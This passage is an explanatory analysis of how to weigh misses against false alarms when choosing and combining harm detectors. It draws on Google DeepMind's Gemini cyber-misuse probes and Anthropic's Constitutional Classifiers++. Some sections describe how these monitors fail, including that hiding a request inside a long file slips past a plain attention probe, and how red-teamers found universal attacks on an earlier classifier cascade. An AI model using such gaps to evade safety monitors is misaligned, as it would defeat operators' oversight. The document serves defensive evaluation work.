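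The published bounded scores are not divided by b − a. On that scale, treating every woman would score at most 0.03² − 0.0166², or 0.000624, whatever the prevalence. The three models with the better overall Brier scores therefore did worse than treating every woman without using a model, in the range where doctors disagree.

Researchers seldom report scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers. Among those with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. These percentages are approximate because Flores and colleagues extracted them with a language model and checked only a handful of papers by hand, but the differences are large enough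 that modest errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

### How Google DeepMind compared detectors for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind compared detectors for requests for help with cyber attacks. The detectors included several designs of probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro) prompted to classify each request. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini services.

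The test data contained five sets of attacks: short requests, requests buried in very long texts, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. It also contained four sets of harmless requests. Two were ordinary traffic, one with short prompts and one with prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The other two contained security questions and conversations that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how a past data breach worked.

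Kramár and colleagues scored each detector by a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 5 on each miss rate, 2 on each false-alarm rate for look-alike requests, and 50 on each false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and used this score on separate validation data to choose the best run and its threshold. They then ranked the detectors by the same score on the test data.

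Kramár and colleagues describe these weights as counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, but the weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. The validation data contained only short attacks and short ordinary traffic, so the rate weight there is 5/50, or 0.1. The paper doesn't state what fraction of requests is harmful. The implied harm ratio would be about 100 if one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 is.

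In an earlier version, the weight on misses was 1 instead of 5, which implies a harm ratio of about 200 at a prevalence of one in 10,000. The paper also reports results with the earlier weights.

| Detector | Rank and test error, miss weight 5 | Rank and test error, miss weight 1 | Long-context attacks missed, miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st, 2.04% | 8th, 1.32% | 6.06% |
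| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2nd, 2.21% | 4th, 0.94% | 13.42% |
| Rolling attention probe | 6th, 2.64% | 2nd, 0.88% | 9.96% |
| Plain attention probe | 9th, 3.53% | 3rd, 0.94% | 92.21% |
| Averaging linear probe | 13th, 6.18% | 9th, 1.63% | 100% |

Flash fell from first to eighth although its verdicts were identical in both comparisons. It has no threshold, so it could not be adjusted to raise fewer false alarms and miss more attacks. The probes' thresholds rose when misses counted for less, and the rolling attention probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 16.71% on short attacks and from 42.46% to 69.61% on the disguised attacks. Flash's miss rates stayed low, but that now helped its ranking little, and its false-alarm rate on short look-alike requests was still 14.09%, twice Pro's.

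A single average also treats the five attack sets as a fixed mixture, although attackers can choose the kind of attack that works best. The plain attention probe shows why this matters. It combines information from the whole text, so a harmful request surrounded by code has little effect on the final score. With a miss weight of 1, the probe let through 92% of long-context attacks but still ranked third, because it raised almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic. An attacker who discovered this could put every request inside a long file.

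The rolling probe avoids most of this problem by taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. With a miss weight of 5, it missed 3.03% of long-context attacks, compared with 87.88% for the plain attention probe. Training a plain attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues chose their weights by looking at error rates rather than by estimating harm. They raised the miss weight from 1 to 5 because the first setting led to extremely high miss rates. They also tried hard limits on false-alarm rates but found the sudden jumps at the limit confusing. Adjusting the weights until the error rates look acceptable is a reasonable way to discover what trade-offs a team will accept, but it doesn't show whether the team would still accept the implied harm ratio of about 1,000 if someone stated it.

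### Gemini 2.5 Pro against Flash

Break-even ratios show more directly how the choice depends on λ. On short ordinary traffic, Pro had a false-alarm rate of 0.20% and Flash had 0.25%. On short attacks, Pro missed 16.01% and Flash missed 8.58%. Choosing Flash over Pro therefore raises the false-alarm rate by 0.05 percentage points and lowers the miss rate by 7.43 points. The two perform equally well at a rate weight of 0.05/7.43, or 0.0067. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, this is a harm ratio of about 67. With that share of harmful requests, a service handling a million requests a day would have about 500 more false alarms and 7.4 fewer misses each day with Flash than with Pro.

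On these two sets, Flash is the better choice at both harm ratios that DeepMind's weights imply, 200 and 1,000. But the result depends on what harmless users ask. If 1% of harmless requests resembled the short look-alike set, where Flash flagged 14.09% and Pro 6.71%, the break-even ratio would rise from 67 to about 170. It would be much higher for a company whose customers are mostly security professionals.

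Sampling error makes the comparison even less certain. Of the 33,132 short ordinary prompts in the test set, Flash flagged about 83 and Pro about 66, a difference of 17. For short attacks, the paper lists 918 test examples, but the miss rates it reports fit 431 examples, with 37 misses for Flash and 69 for Pro. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in miss rates is about 3 to 12 percentage points in Flash's favor. The interval for the difference in false-alarm rates includes zero, so Flash may have both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate.

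The corresponding 95% interval for the break-even ratio extends to about 240. On these two sets, an operator who believes λ is 1,000 can choose Flash with some confidence, but one who believes it is 100 can't be sure which model is better. Counting the requests on which the two models disagreed would probably narrow the interval, since both classified the same prompts.

The overall ranking depends on even smaller counts. On 812 long ordinary prompts, Flash raised 6 false alarms (0.74%) and Pro raised 2 (0.25%). If this false-alarm rate has a weight of 50 and each miss rate has a weight of 1, that difference of four prompts counts as much as a difference of 25 percentage points in one of the miss rates.

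The paper's error bars don't settle such comparisons, because they measure different things for probes and language models. A probe's error bars show how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a language model's show the uncertainty from a limited test set. The probes were evaluated on the same test set, but their error bars leave out that uncertainty.

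The evidence that the rolling probe beats the simpler linear and attention designs is firmer, because it did so in more than 99% of resamplings of the training runs. Against the two other leading designs it won about half the time, so the data don't show which of the three is best. Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe for further experiments over a variant with a lower test error because the variant's results varied far more. They also write that this variant outperforms all the language models, but it ranks behind both Flash and Pro in their main table.

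The best results came from a cascade, in which the rolling probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade with Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Sending more requests to Flash raised the error, because the probe was right more often than Flash on the cases where it was confident. The cascade with Flash did better than one with Pro at every cost.

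These gains are less certain than they look. Most of the error bars overlap, and the published curves come from trying many pairs of thresholds on the test data, which favours pairs that did well on that data by chance. The best pair also depends on the weights of 5, 2 and 50, so an operator with a different harm ratio would need different thresholds and might send a very different share of requests to Flash.

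## Combining the scores of several detectors

An operator with two good detectors can run both and combine their results to reach operating points that neither reaches alone. The best way to combine their full scores doesn't depend on the harm ratio λ, so the operator can build the combination before settling λ. With simpler combinations that use fewer resources, the best choice does depend on λ.

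### Flagging when either detector fires or only when both do

The simplest detectors output only yes or no. With two of them, the service can flag an item when *either* fires or only when *both* do. Medicine has long used both rules. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, list COVID-19 antibody surveys that used each one. In Slovenia, a person counted as positive after two positive tests, while in three South African communities a positive result on either of two tests was enough.

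Suppose the invented service, which receives a million items a day, 100 of them harmful, buys two new detectors. Each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the "either" rule misses only the 4% of harmful items that both detectors miss (0.2 × 0.2), and its false-alarm rate is just under 0.2%. The "both" rule has a false-alarm rate of only 0.0001%, but it misses 36% of harmful items. The last column of the table shows the results if the detectors tend to miss the same items, so that 15% of harmful items get past both.

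| Rule | False alarms a day | Misses a day, independent errors | Misses a day, 15% missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Either | 1,999 | 4 | 15 |
| Both | 1 | 36 | 25 |

In every column, the figures for "either" and "both" average to the figure for one detector. This holds for any two detectors with equal error rates, because the two rules together always produce as many flags as the two detectors together. An item that only one detector flags adds one flag to each total, since only "either" flags it. An item that both detectors flag adds two flags to each total, since both rules flag it. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives formulas for the two rules that include a term for shared errors. The term has opposite signs in the two formulas, so it cancels when we add them.

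Expected cost is a weighted sum of the two error rates, so the expected costs of the two rules also average to that of a single detector. At every harm ratio, at least one of the rules is therefore as good as a single detector, however the errors are correlated. If the detectors have different error rates, the better rule is only guaranteed to have an expected cost no higher than the average of the two detectors, which may be higher than that of the better detector.

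Which rule is better depends on the harm ratio, λ. If the detectors' errors are independent, moving from "both" to "either" adds 1,998 false alarms a day and prevents 32 misses, so the two rules' errors are equally harmful when λ is about 62. At λ = 1,000, the errors under "either" are as harmful as 5,999 false alarms a day, compared with 21,000 for one detector. At λ = 10, the errors under "both" are as harmful as 361 false alarms a day, compared with 1,200 for one detector. Near λ = 62, all three options are about equally harmful, so an operator who believes λ is close to that value gains almost nothing from the second detector under these rules.

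Shared misses raise the break-even ratio to about 200, because "either" now catches only 10 items that "both" lets through. They also make "either" much less useful. At λ = 1,000, its weighted loss is 16,999, which is 19% lower than one detector's, compared with 71% lower when errors are independent. The reason, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, is that when tests depend on each other in this way, the second test is less sensitive among the people the first one missed. Here, the second detector catches 5 of the 20 items that the first one misses, while an independent detector would catch 16.

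Shared misses help an operator with a low λ, because "both" then misses 25 items instead of 36. Shared false alarms reduce the total for "either" but raise it for "both". If half of each detector's false alarms are on the same items, "either" causes 1,500 a day instead of 1,999, and "both" causes 500 instead of 1. An operator who plans to use "either" should therefore look for detectors that miss different attacks, while one who plans to use "both" should look for detectors that raise false alarms on different requests.

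The error rates of two separate detectors don't determine the error rate of the combination. Böttcher and colleagues give limits on the combined rate that hold however the tests depend on each other. For the two detectors here, flagging an item when either detector flags it could miss from 0% to 20% of harmful items, and flagging it only when both do could miss from 20% to 40%. To narrow these ranges, the operator has to run both detectors on the same harmful items and count how many both miss.

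The operator should also compare the pair with a single detector at a lower threshold. If the detectors' errors are independent, the "either" rule dominates the service's older operating points B (2,000 false alarms and 16 misses) and C (10,000 false alarms and 6 misses). If they share 15 misses, the rule is barely better than B, which needs only one detector.

With three detectors, a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. If a third detector has the same error rates and all the errors are independent, a vote of two out of three gives 3 false alarms and about 10 misses a day. This vote results in less total harm than flagging when any of the three fires, if λ is below about 310. The large gain depends on independence, which is doubtful for detectors built from similar language models.

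### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most of the recent evidence on shared errors concerns language models that grade other models' answers, usually called judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for n equally correlated judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, gives the same answer: 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that its nine judges were worth between 2.0 and 2.4 independent votes.

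A correlation of 0.21 is less damaging for a pair of detectors. If the invented service's two detectors had misses with that correlation, 7.4% of harmful items would get past both, compared with 4% under independence and 15% in the example above. The break-even ratio would be about 79. The second detector would keep most of its benefit, but a tenth would add very little.

Buying detectors from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between models that were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among their most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. An operator who picks the most accurate detectors may therefore end up with those whose errors overlap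 most.

Even different kinds of model can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised "decision models" and found that both tended to be wrong about the same items. Passing items from one kind to the other brought only small gains. Some of the overlap may come from the human labels, since raters disagreed about some items, but the study could not separate the possible causes.

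These judges mostly graded the quality of answers, so the correlations may be different for safety detectors. Hossain and colleagues also found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a small group, as well as on the average correlation. This probably applies to safety detectors too, because it concerns voting in general. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

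### The likelihood ratio of all the scores

Graded scores provide more information than a "yes" or "no" from each detector. Suppose two calibrated detectors each give a request a 0.5% probability of being harmful. If λ is 100, Elkan's threshold is about 1%, so neither detector flags the request. But if only 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, each score is about 50 times more common among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If the detectors are independent, the pair of scores is about 2,500 times more common among harmful requests, and the probability of harm is about 20%. This is far above the threshold, so the service should block the request, but it would allow it under either the "either" rule or the "both" rule.

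If the two detectors always gave the same score, the second would add no information and the probability would still be 0.5%. The best combination therefore has to account for the dependence between their scores.

An operator can combine the scores into one by calculating their joint likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that exact set of scores on a harmful item divided by its probability on a harmless one. As with single requests, expected cost is lowest when the service flags every item whose likelihood ratio is at least (1 − π)/(λπ). The harm ratio λ affects only this threshold, not how the scores should be combined. Two managers who disagree about λ can therefore use the same combined score with different thresholds, and a company that revises its estimate of λ only has to change the threshold.

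When only one of the two yes-or-no detectors above fires, the likelihood ratio is about 160 if their errors are independent. With a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 9,999/λ, which falls below 160 when λ exceeds 62. The rule then changes from requiring both detectors to fire to requiring only one. With 15% shared misses, the likelihood ratio for a lone flag is only 50, and the rule changes at λ = 200.

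*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to prove that no way of combining yes-or-no detectors has a better ROC curve at any point than ranking their joint outputs by likelihood ratio. The paper also shows that if two detectors make independent errors and each is better than chance, flagging when either one flags and flagging only when both do each give a point strictly above the convex hull of the individual detectors' ROC points.

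Both rules can perform badly when the detectors aren't independent. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, two weak detectors both flag 50% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, and neither flags 20% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. They disagree on the remaining 30% of harmful items and 80% of harmless ones. The "either" rule therefore has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 90%, which is worse than guessing. Flagging items on which the detectors agree, including those that neither detector flags, has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. No weighted vote with positive weights can express that rule. Real detectors are unlikely to be this odd, but the example shows why the operator should estimate the detectors' joint behaviour instead of assuming that more flags always mean more danger.

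For graded scores, *Combining several screening tests* proves the corresponding result for cancer markers. The best combination is the *risk score*, the probability of disease given all the markers. It ranks patients in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so either can be used with a suitable threshold. An operator can therefore train a small model to predict harm from all the detectors' scores. If the model's probabilities are right, its output is the best combination at every λ. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* notes that the same ranking minimises expected loss however the two errors are weighted.

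The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the ROC curve of a likelihood-ratio test is also concave, so it already matches its convex hull. An operator who uses this test needs to randomise between thresholds only when many items share the same likelihood ratio and a budget falls between two adjacent points on the curve.

### When the best combination depends on the harm ratio

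Operators often combine the scores with a simpler formula, such as a weighted average. If the likelihood ratio doesn't follow that formula, the best weights can change with the threshold, and therefore with λ.

In an invented example, two detectors, one steady and one erratic, each give harmless items an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The steady detector gives harmful items an average score of 2, with the same standard deviation. The erratic detector gives them an average score of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 3, so some score extremely high and others very low. All the scores are independent and follow bell curves. The table gives the share of harmful items that two weighted averages of the scores catch.

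| Weights (steady : erratic) | Caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 39% | 70% |
| 5 : 1 | 23% | 80% |

When the limit on false alarms is strict, only very high scores count, and most of those come from the erratic detector. The steady detector should get far more weight if the limit is looser. An operator who doesn't know λ can't choose between these two weightings, but the likelihood ratio would catch at least as much as either of them at both false-alarm rates.

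*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, by Meisner, Carone and colleagues, works within this restriction by choosing the combination that catches the most cases at one fixed false-alarm rate. This suits a company with a fixed budget, but a new budget may require reweighting the detectors. Some ensemble methods go further and account for how harmful each type of error is during training.

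Estimating the likelihood ratio directly requires enough examples of each pattern of detector answers. Ten yes-or-no detectors can produce 1,024 patterns, and a test set with 100 harmful items would leave most of them without a harmful example. Graded scores make the problem worse, since almost every combination of scores is unique. Barreno and colleagues tested their method with five classifiers, which produce only 32 patterns, on four public datasets with 1,000 to about 30,000 training examples. The combination had a better ROC curve than the individual classifiers on both the training data and new data. They say its robustness to estimation errors is uncertain. Computing time also doubles with each added classifier. Combining 20 took less than a minute, but they estimate that 40 would take almost a year and a half.

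Even with two detectors, the choice can be uncertain when harmful examples are scarce. In the example with shared misses, the break-even ratio of 200 depends on the 10 harmful items that exactly one detector caught, so it could be anywhere from about 110 to 410. A formula with few parameters, such as a logistic regression on the scores, needs far less data than a count of every pattern, but it may rank items wrongly in the same way a weighted average does.

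Another reason to depart from the likelihood ratio is the compute it requires, because calculating it for every request means running every detector on every request.

### Cascades with one or two thresholds

Under the "both" rule, running the detectors in sequence saves compute. The detector that needs less compute runs first, and the second only has to check the items that the first one flags. In the invented service, a first detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate would pass on only 1,080 of the million daily items. Under the "either" rule, running them in sequence saves almost nothing, because the second detector has to check the other 998,920. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in sequence gives the same error rates as running both tests on everyone.

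An operator who wants to save money therefore has a reason to choose "both", which is the better rule only when λ is low. The usual remedy is to give the cheap detector a much lower threshold. Suppose it then flags 5% of harmless items and misses only 2% of harmful ones, while the costly detector still flags 0.1% of harmless items and misses 20% of harmful ones. Together they miss between 20% and 22% of harmful items, depending on how many misses they share, and they raise no more false alarms than the costly detector alone. The costly detector runs on only about 5% of traffic.

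A cascade can also have two thresholds. It lets items through below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends only the items in between to the detector that needs more compute, as in the Gemini cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested. Doctors do something similar when they give a second test only to patients whose first result was indeterminate, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls "believe the extreme".

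Where the two thresholds belong follows from comparing costs item by item. Let p be the cheap detector's calibrated probability of harm. Suppose the costly detector catches a share h of harmful items and flags a share f of harmless ones, whatever the cheap score was, and each run costs k, measured in false alarms. Letting the item through costs λp and flagging it costs 1 − p. Asking the costly detector costs k + λp(1 − h) + (1 − p)f. That is the cheapest option when p lies between

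(k + f) / (λh + f) and (1 − f − k) / (λ(1 − h) + 1 − f).

With h = 0.8, f = 0.02 and k = 0.001, a service with λ = 100 should escalate items in the band where the probability of harm is between about 0.03% and 4.7%. At λ = 1,000, both thresholds are roughly a tenth as high, at about 0.003% and 0.5%. An operator that uses the wrong λ therefore also sends the wrong items to the costly detector. It can't correct this afterwards by adjusting the final threshold, because items outside the band have no score from that detector.

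Shared errors affect the two ends of the band differently. Below the lower threshold, the cascade works like the "both" rule, since the second detector can't flag an item that the first has let through. Little is lost if the second detector would have missed the same items. Above the upper threshold, the cascade works like the "either" rule, and shared misses make it less useful. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which models such cascades for mammography, also finds that correlation has opposite effects on the two sides.

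### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of combined detectors. It describes four successive systems that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained these systems, like their predecessors, on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules, or "constitution".

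The oldest of the four systems had one detector for requests and another for answers. Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange" detector that scores the answer together with the request. Some harmful exchanges look harmless when either half is scored alone, and no rule for combining two scores can recover information that neither contains. The new detector used about 50% more compute than the pair.

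To reduce that computation, Anthropic built a cascade of two exchange detectors. The first used about a third as much compute as the second, screened all traffic, and passed on about 10% of it. Cunningham and colleagues set the first detector's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from earlier *red-teaming*, in which people try to defeat the safeguards. They set the second detector's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They had used the same 0.1% flag rate for the two earlier systems.

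The cheap detector accounted for about 77% of this cascade's running cost, because it had to read everything. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, which reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed and so costs almost nothing to run. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a detector based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (Haiku detector's score).

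Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. If two detectors are calibrated and independent, the logarithm of their joint likelihood ratio is the sum of their logits plus a constant, so an equally weighted average ranks exchanges in the same order as that ratio. Anthropic's weights are close to equal, so the formula is a reasonable approximation if the detectors' errors are only weakly related. But the weights are fixed, and they may not be the best ones at a much higher or lower false-alarm rate.

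Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of detectors on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. When every system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku-based detector, and the two together let through far less harm than either alone. Pairing two external detectors brought only a modest gain, probably because their scores had a higher rank correlation with each other than the probe's scores had with the Haiku detector's. The correlation was measured on attacks, so it is evidence about shared misses but not shared false alarms. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external detectors did.

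That comparison somewhat overstates the ensembles' performance, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights to minimise successful attacks on the same test set they used to report the results. The bias is probably small for the combination of the probe and the Haiku detector, which had only one weight to tune and did nearly as well with equal weights.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", in which the system scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku detector, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which would have led to refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper measured it on all traffic. The 0.05% figure is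 therefore close to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer detectors | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange detector | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two exchange detectors | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe and Haiku detector | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

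The final system uses about 1/40 as much computing as the exchange detector and 1/8 as much as the earlier cascade. If the Haiku detector uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the earlier cascade used a third of a unit for the low-compute detector plus 10% of a unit, or about 0.43 units. The final system uses only 0.055 units. Some of the 40-fold saving came from a newer model and better software, which cut the high-compute detector's own computing to about a third, rather than from combining detectors.

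The refusal rates don't show that adding the probe reduced refusals. Anthropic's summary compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it had reported for its original system, a fall of 87%. But a newer version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two systems immediately before the final one refused less than it does. Small differences between these rates may mean little, because they come from different periods and partly from different guarded models.

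The red-teaming produced too few high-risk findings to rank the last three systems. A finding is "high-risk" if the attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such findings on average, and at most one almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce at most one about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, which is some evidence that Anthropic's changes made attacks harder.

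For the campaigns against the two cascades, Anthropic also changed the bounties, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking criteria. No participant found a universal attack on either cascade, meaning one that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal attacks on the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

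Findings per thousand attempts also don't measure the miss rate, because red-teamers keep changing their attacks and seldom send the same mixture as real attackers. To work out the harm ratio implied by Anthropic's settings, an operator would need to know how many misses a slightly lower threshold on the final score would have prevented, and how many a slightly lower threshold for escalation by the probe would have prevented. The published figures include neither number.

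## Ensembles trained with costs, and whether the costs must be known first

An operator who trains an *ensemble* of models together, instead of combining finished detectors, can build the harm ratio λ into the training. The ensemble then suits that one ratio, and the operator may have to retrain it when the estimate of λ changes. In most experiments, training without λ and moving the threshold afterwards works better, as long as the scores are calibrated. The main exception is a model that is too simple for its data.

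### Where costs can enter

*Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (Petrides and Verbeke, 2020) sorts the methods by whether costs take effect before, during or after training. The table gives examples.

| Method | Where λ enters | What a new λ requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting or resampling the examples | Before training | Retraining every model |
| AdaCost and similar boosting methods | During training | Retraining every model |
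| Moving the threshold | After training | Changing one number |
| MetaCost | After training, through new labels | Relabelling the examples and retraining the final model |

Before training, the operator can give each harmful example a weight of λ and each harmless one a weight of 1, or, with the same aim, discard harmless examples at random until one in λ remains. If a share p of some kind of request is harmful before the discarding, the share afterwards is λp/(λp + 1 − p), which is above one half exactly when p is above 1/(1 + λ). An ordinary classifier trained on the remaining examples, which flags whatever is more likely harmful than not, therefore applies Elkan's threshold of 1/(1 + λ).

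Elkan proved a theorem of this kind but also argued that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Resampling also works badly at high ratios. With λ = 1,000, an operator who resamples by dropping harmless examples discards 99.9% of them. Copying each harmful example 1,000 times keeps all the data, but the model may memorise those few examples.

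### A boosting update with costs

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, builds an ensemble from weak classifiers, each only a little better than guessing. All examples start with equal weight, and each round has three steps.

1. Train a weak classifier on the weighted examples and add up the weight of the examples it gets wrong. Call this total ε.
2. Give the classifier a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is larger when ε is smaller.
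3. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and the weight of each correctly classified one by e^(−α), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The next classifier therefore concentrates on the previous one's mistakes. The finished ensemble flags an item when the votes for "harmful" outweigh the votes for "harmless".

AdaCost, from 1999, adds costs to this procedure. Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, set out its update alongside those of its rivals. Each example has a cost c, scaled here so that the largest is 1, and its starting weight is proportional to c. The update multiplies the weight of a misclassified example by e^(αβ) with β = (1 + c)/2, and the weight of a correctly classified one by e^(−αβ) with β = (1 − c)/2. The vote becomes

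α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where r is the sum of weight times β over the correctly classified examples, minus the same sum over the misclassified ones.

An invented training set has 10 harmful and 900 harmless examples. With λ = 10, c is 1 for harmful examples and 0.1 for harmless ones. The first weak classifier misses 2 harmful examples and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones. Its vote is 1.03 under AdaBoost and 0.29 under AdaCost. The table shows how each method changes the examples' weights before rescaling.

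| Example | AdaBoost | AdaCost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, missed | × 2.81 | × 1.34 |
| Harmless, flagged | × 2.81 | × 1.17 |
| Harmful, caught | × 0.36 | × 1.00 |
| Harmless, let through | × 0.36 | × 0.88 |

AdaBoost treats misses and false alarms alike. AdaCost raises the weight of a miss more than that of a false alarm, and keeps the full weight of harmful examples the classifier caught. Because λ affects the starting weights and every later update, changing λ changes what all the weak classifiers learn.

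The update can also give a fairly accurate classifier a negative vote. With c = 1, catching a harmful example adds nothing to r, while missing one subtracts its full weight. If the training set had 90 harmful examples and the classifier caught 54 of them, with the same 100 false alarms, its vote would be −0.03. The ensemble would then treat its flags as evidence that an item is harmless, although it was right about 60% of the harmful examples and 89% of the harmless ones. Nikolaou and colleagues cite earlier complaints about such negative votes. They stopped training whenever no classifier with a positive vote was available, which left AdaCost with small ensembles and may partly explain its poor results in their tests.

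### MetaCost step by step

Pedro Domingos published MetaCost in 1999, a method for making any classifier sensitive to costs without changing how it learns. Tian and Zhang (2018) summarise the procedure in *THORS*.

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and train a classifier on each. This is known as *bagging*.
2. Use the classifiers' votes to estimate each training example's probability of harm.
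3. Replace each example's label with the cheaper decision, which is "harmful" if the probability is at least 1/(1 + λ).
4. Train one ordinary classifier on the new labels.

At λ = 10 the threshold in the third step is 0.091. A harmless example with an estimated probability of harm of 0.15 gets the label "harmful", and a harmful example with a probability of 0.05 gets "harmless". At λ = 100 the threshold is 0.0099, and both examples get the label "harmful". The final classifier therefore learns the boundary for one value of λ. Its scores don't estimate the probability of harm, so the operator can't adjust them later with Elkan's formula. The bagged classifiers from the first two steps remain valid for any λ.

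Waikato's *Metacost*, a page in the documentation of the WEKA machine-learning toolkit, states that MetaCost should give results similar to those of bagging and then choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Unlike bagging, MetaCost produces a single model, which is faster and may be easier to interpret. Petrides and Verbeke note that these single models often perform worse than the ensembles they replace. An operator who wants one fast model could instead train it to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, and could then choose λ after training.

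### Moving the threshold against training with costs

*Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) compared these approaches on 12 public datasets, using bagged decision trees. Sheng and Ling searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost on the training data, using cross-validation so that no model scored an example it had been trained on. When two thresholds tied, they chose the one in the wider "valley" of the cost curve, where a small error in the threshold raises the cost less.

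One experiment made each class's errors more costly the rarer the class was. Another used cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1, with the false alarm as the costlier error. Each method's cost was plotted at four settings, and a method won if its cost was lower at three or more of them. The table gives wins, ties and losses over the 12 datasets.

| Comparison | Costs set by class sizes | Ratios from 2:1 to 20:1 |
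|---|---|---|
| Searched threshold against MetaCost | 9–1–2 | 6–3–3 |
| Searched threshold against weighting | 6–1–5 | 7–2–3 |
| Elkan's threshold against MetaCost | – | 6–0–6 |
| Elkan's threshold against weighting | – | 5–0–7 |

The searched threshold was clearly better than MetaCost, but its small lead over weighting could be due to chance. It also did better than Elkan's threshold on nine of the datasets, probably because the trees' probabilities were badly calibrated. The second experiment is less informative about safety detectors because a miss carried less weight than a false alarm in it.

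Searching for a threshold is also quick to repeat. Tian and Zhang's method sorts the validation scores and finds the threshold with the lowest total cost in one pass, so a new λ requires only another pass. They report that on three real datasets the method usually led to a lower total cost than MetaCost or resampling by cost.

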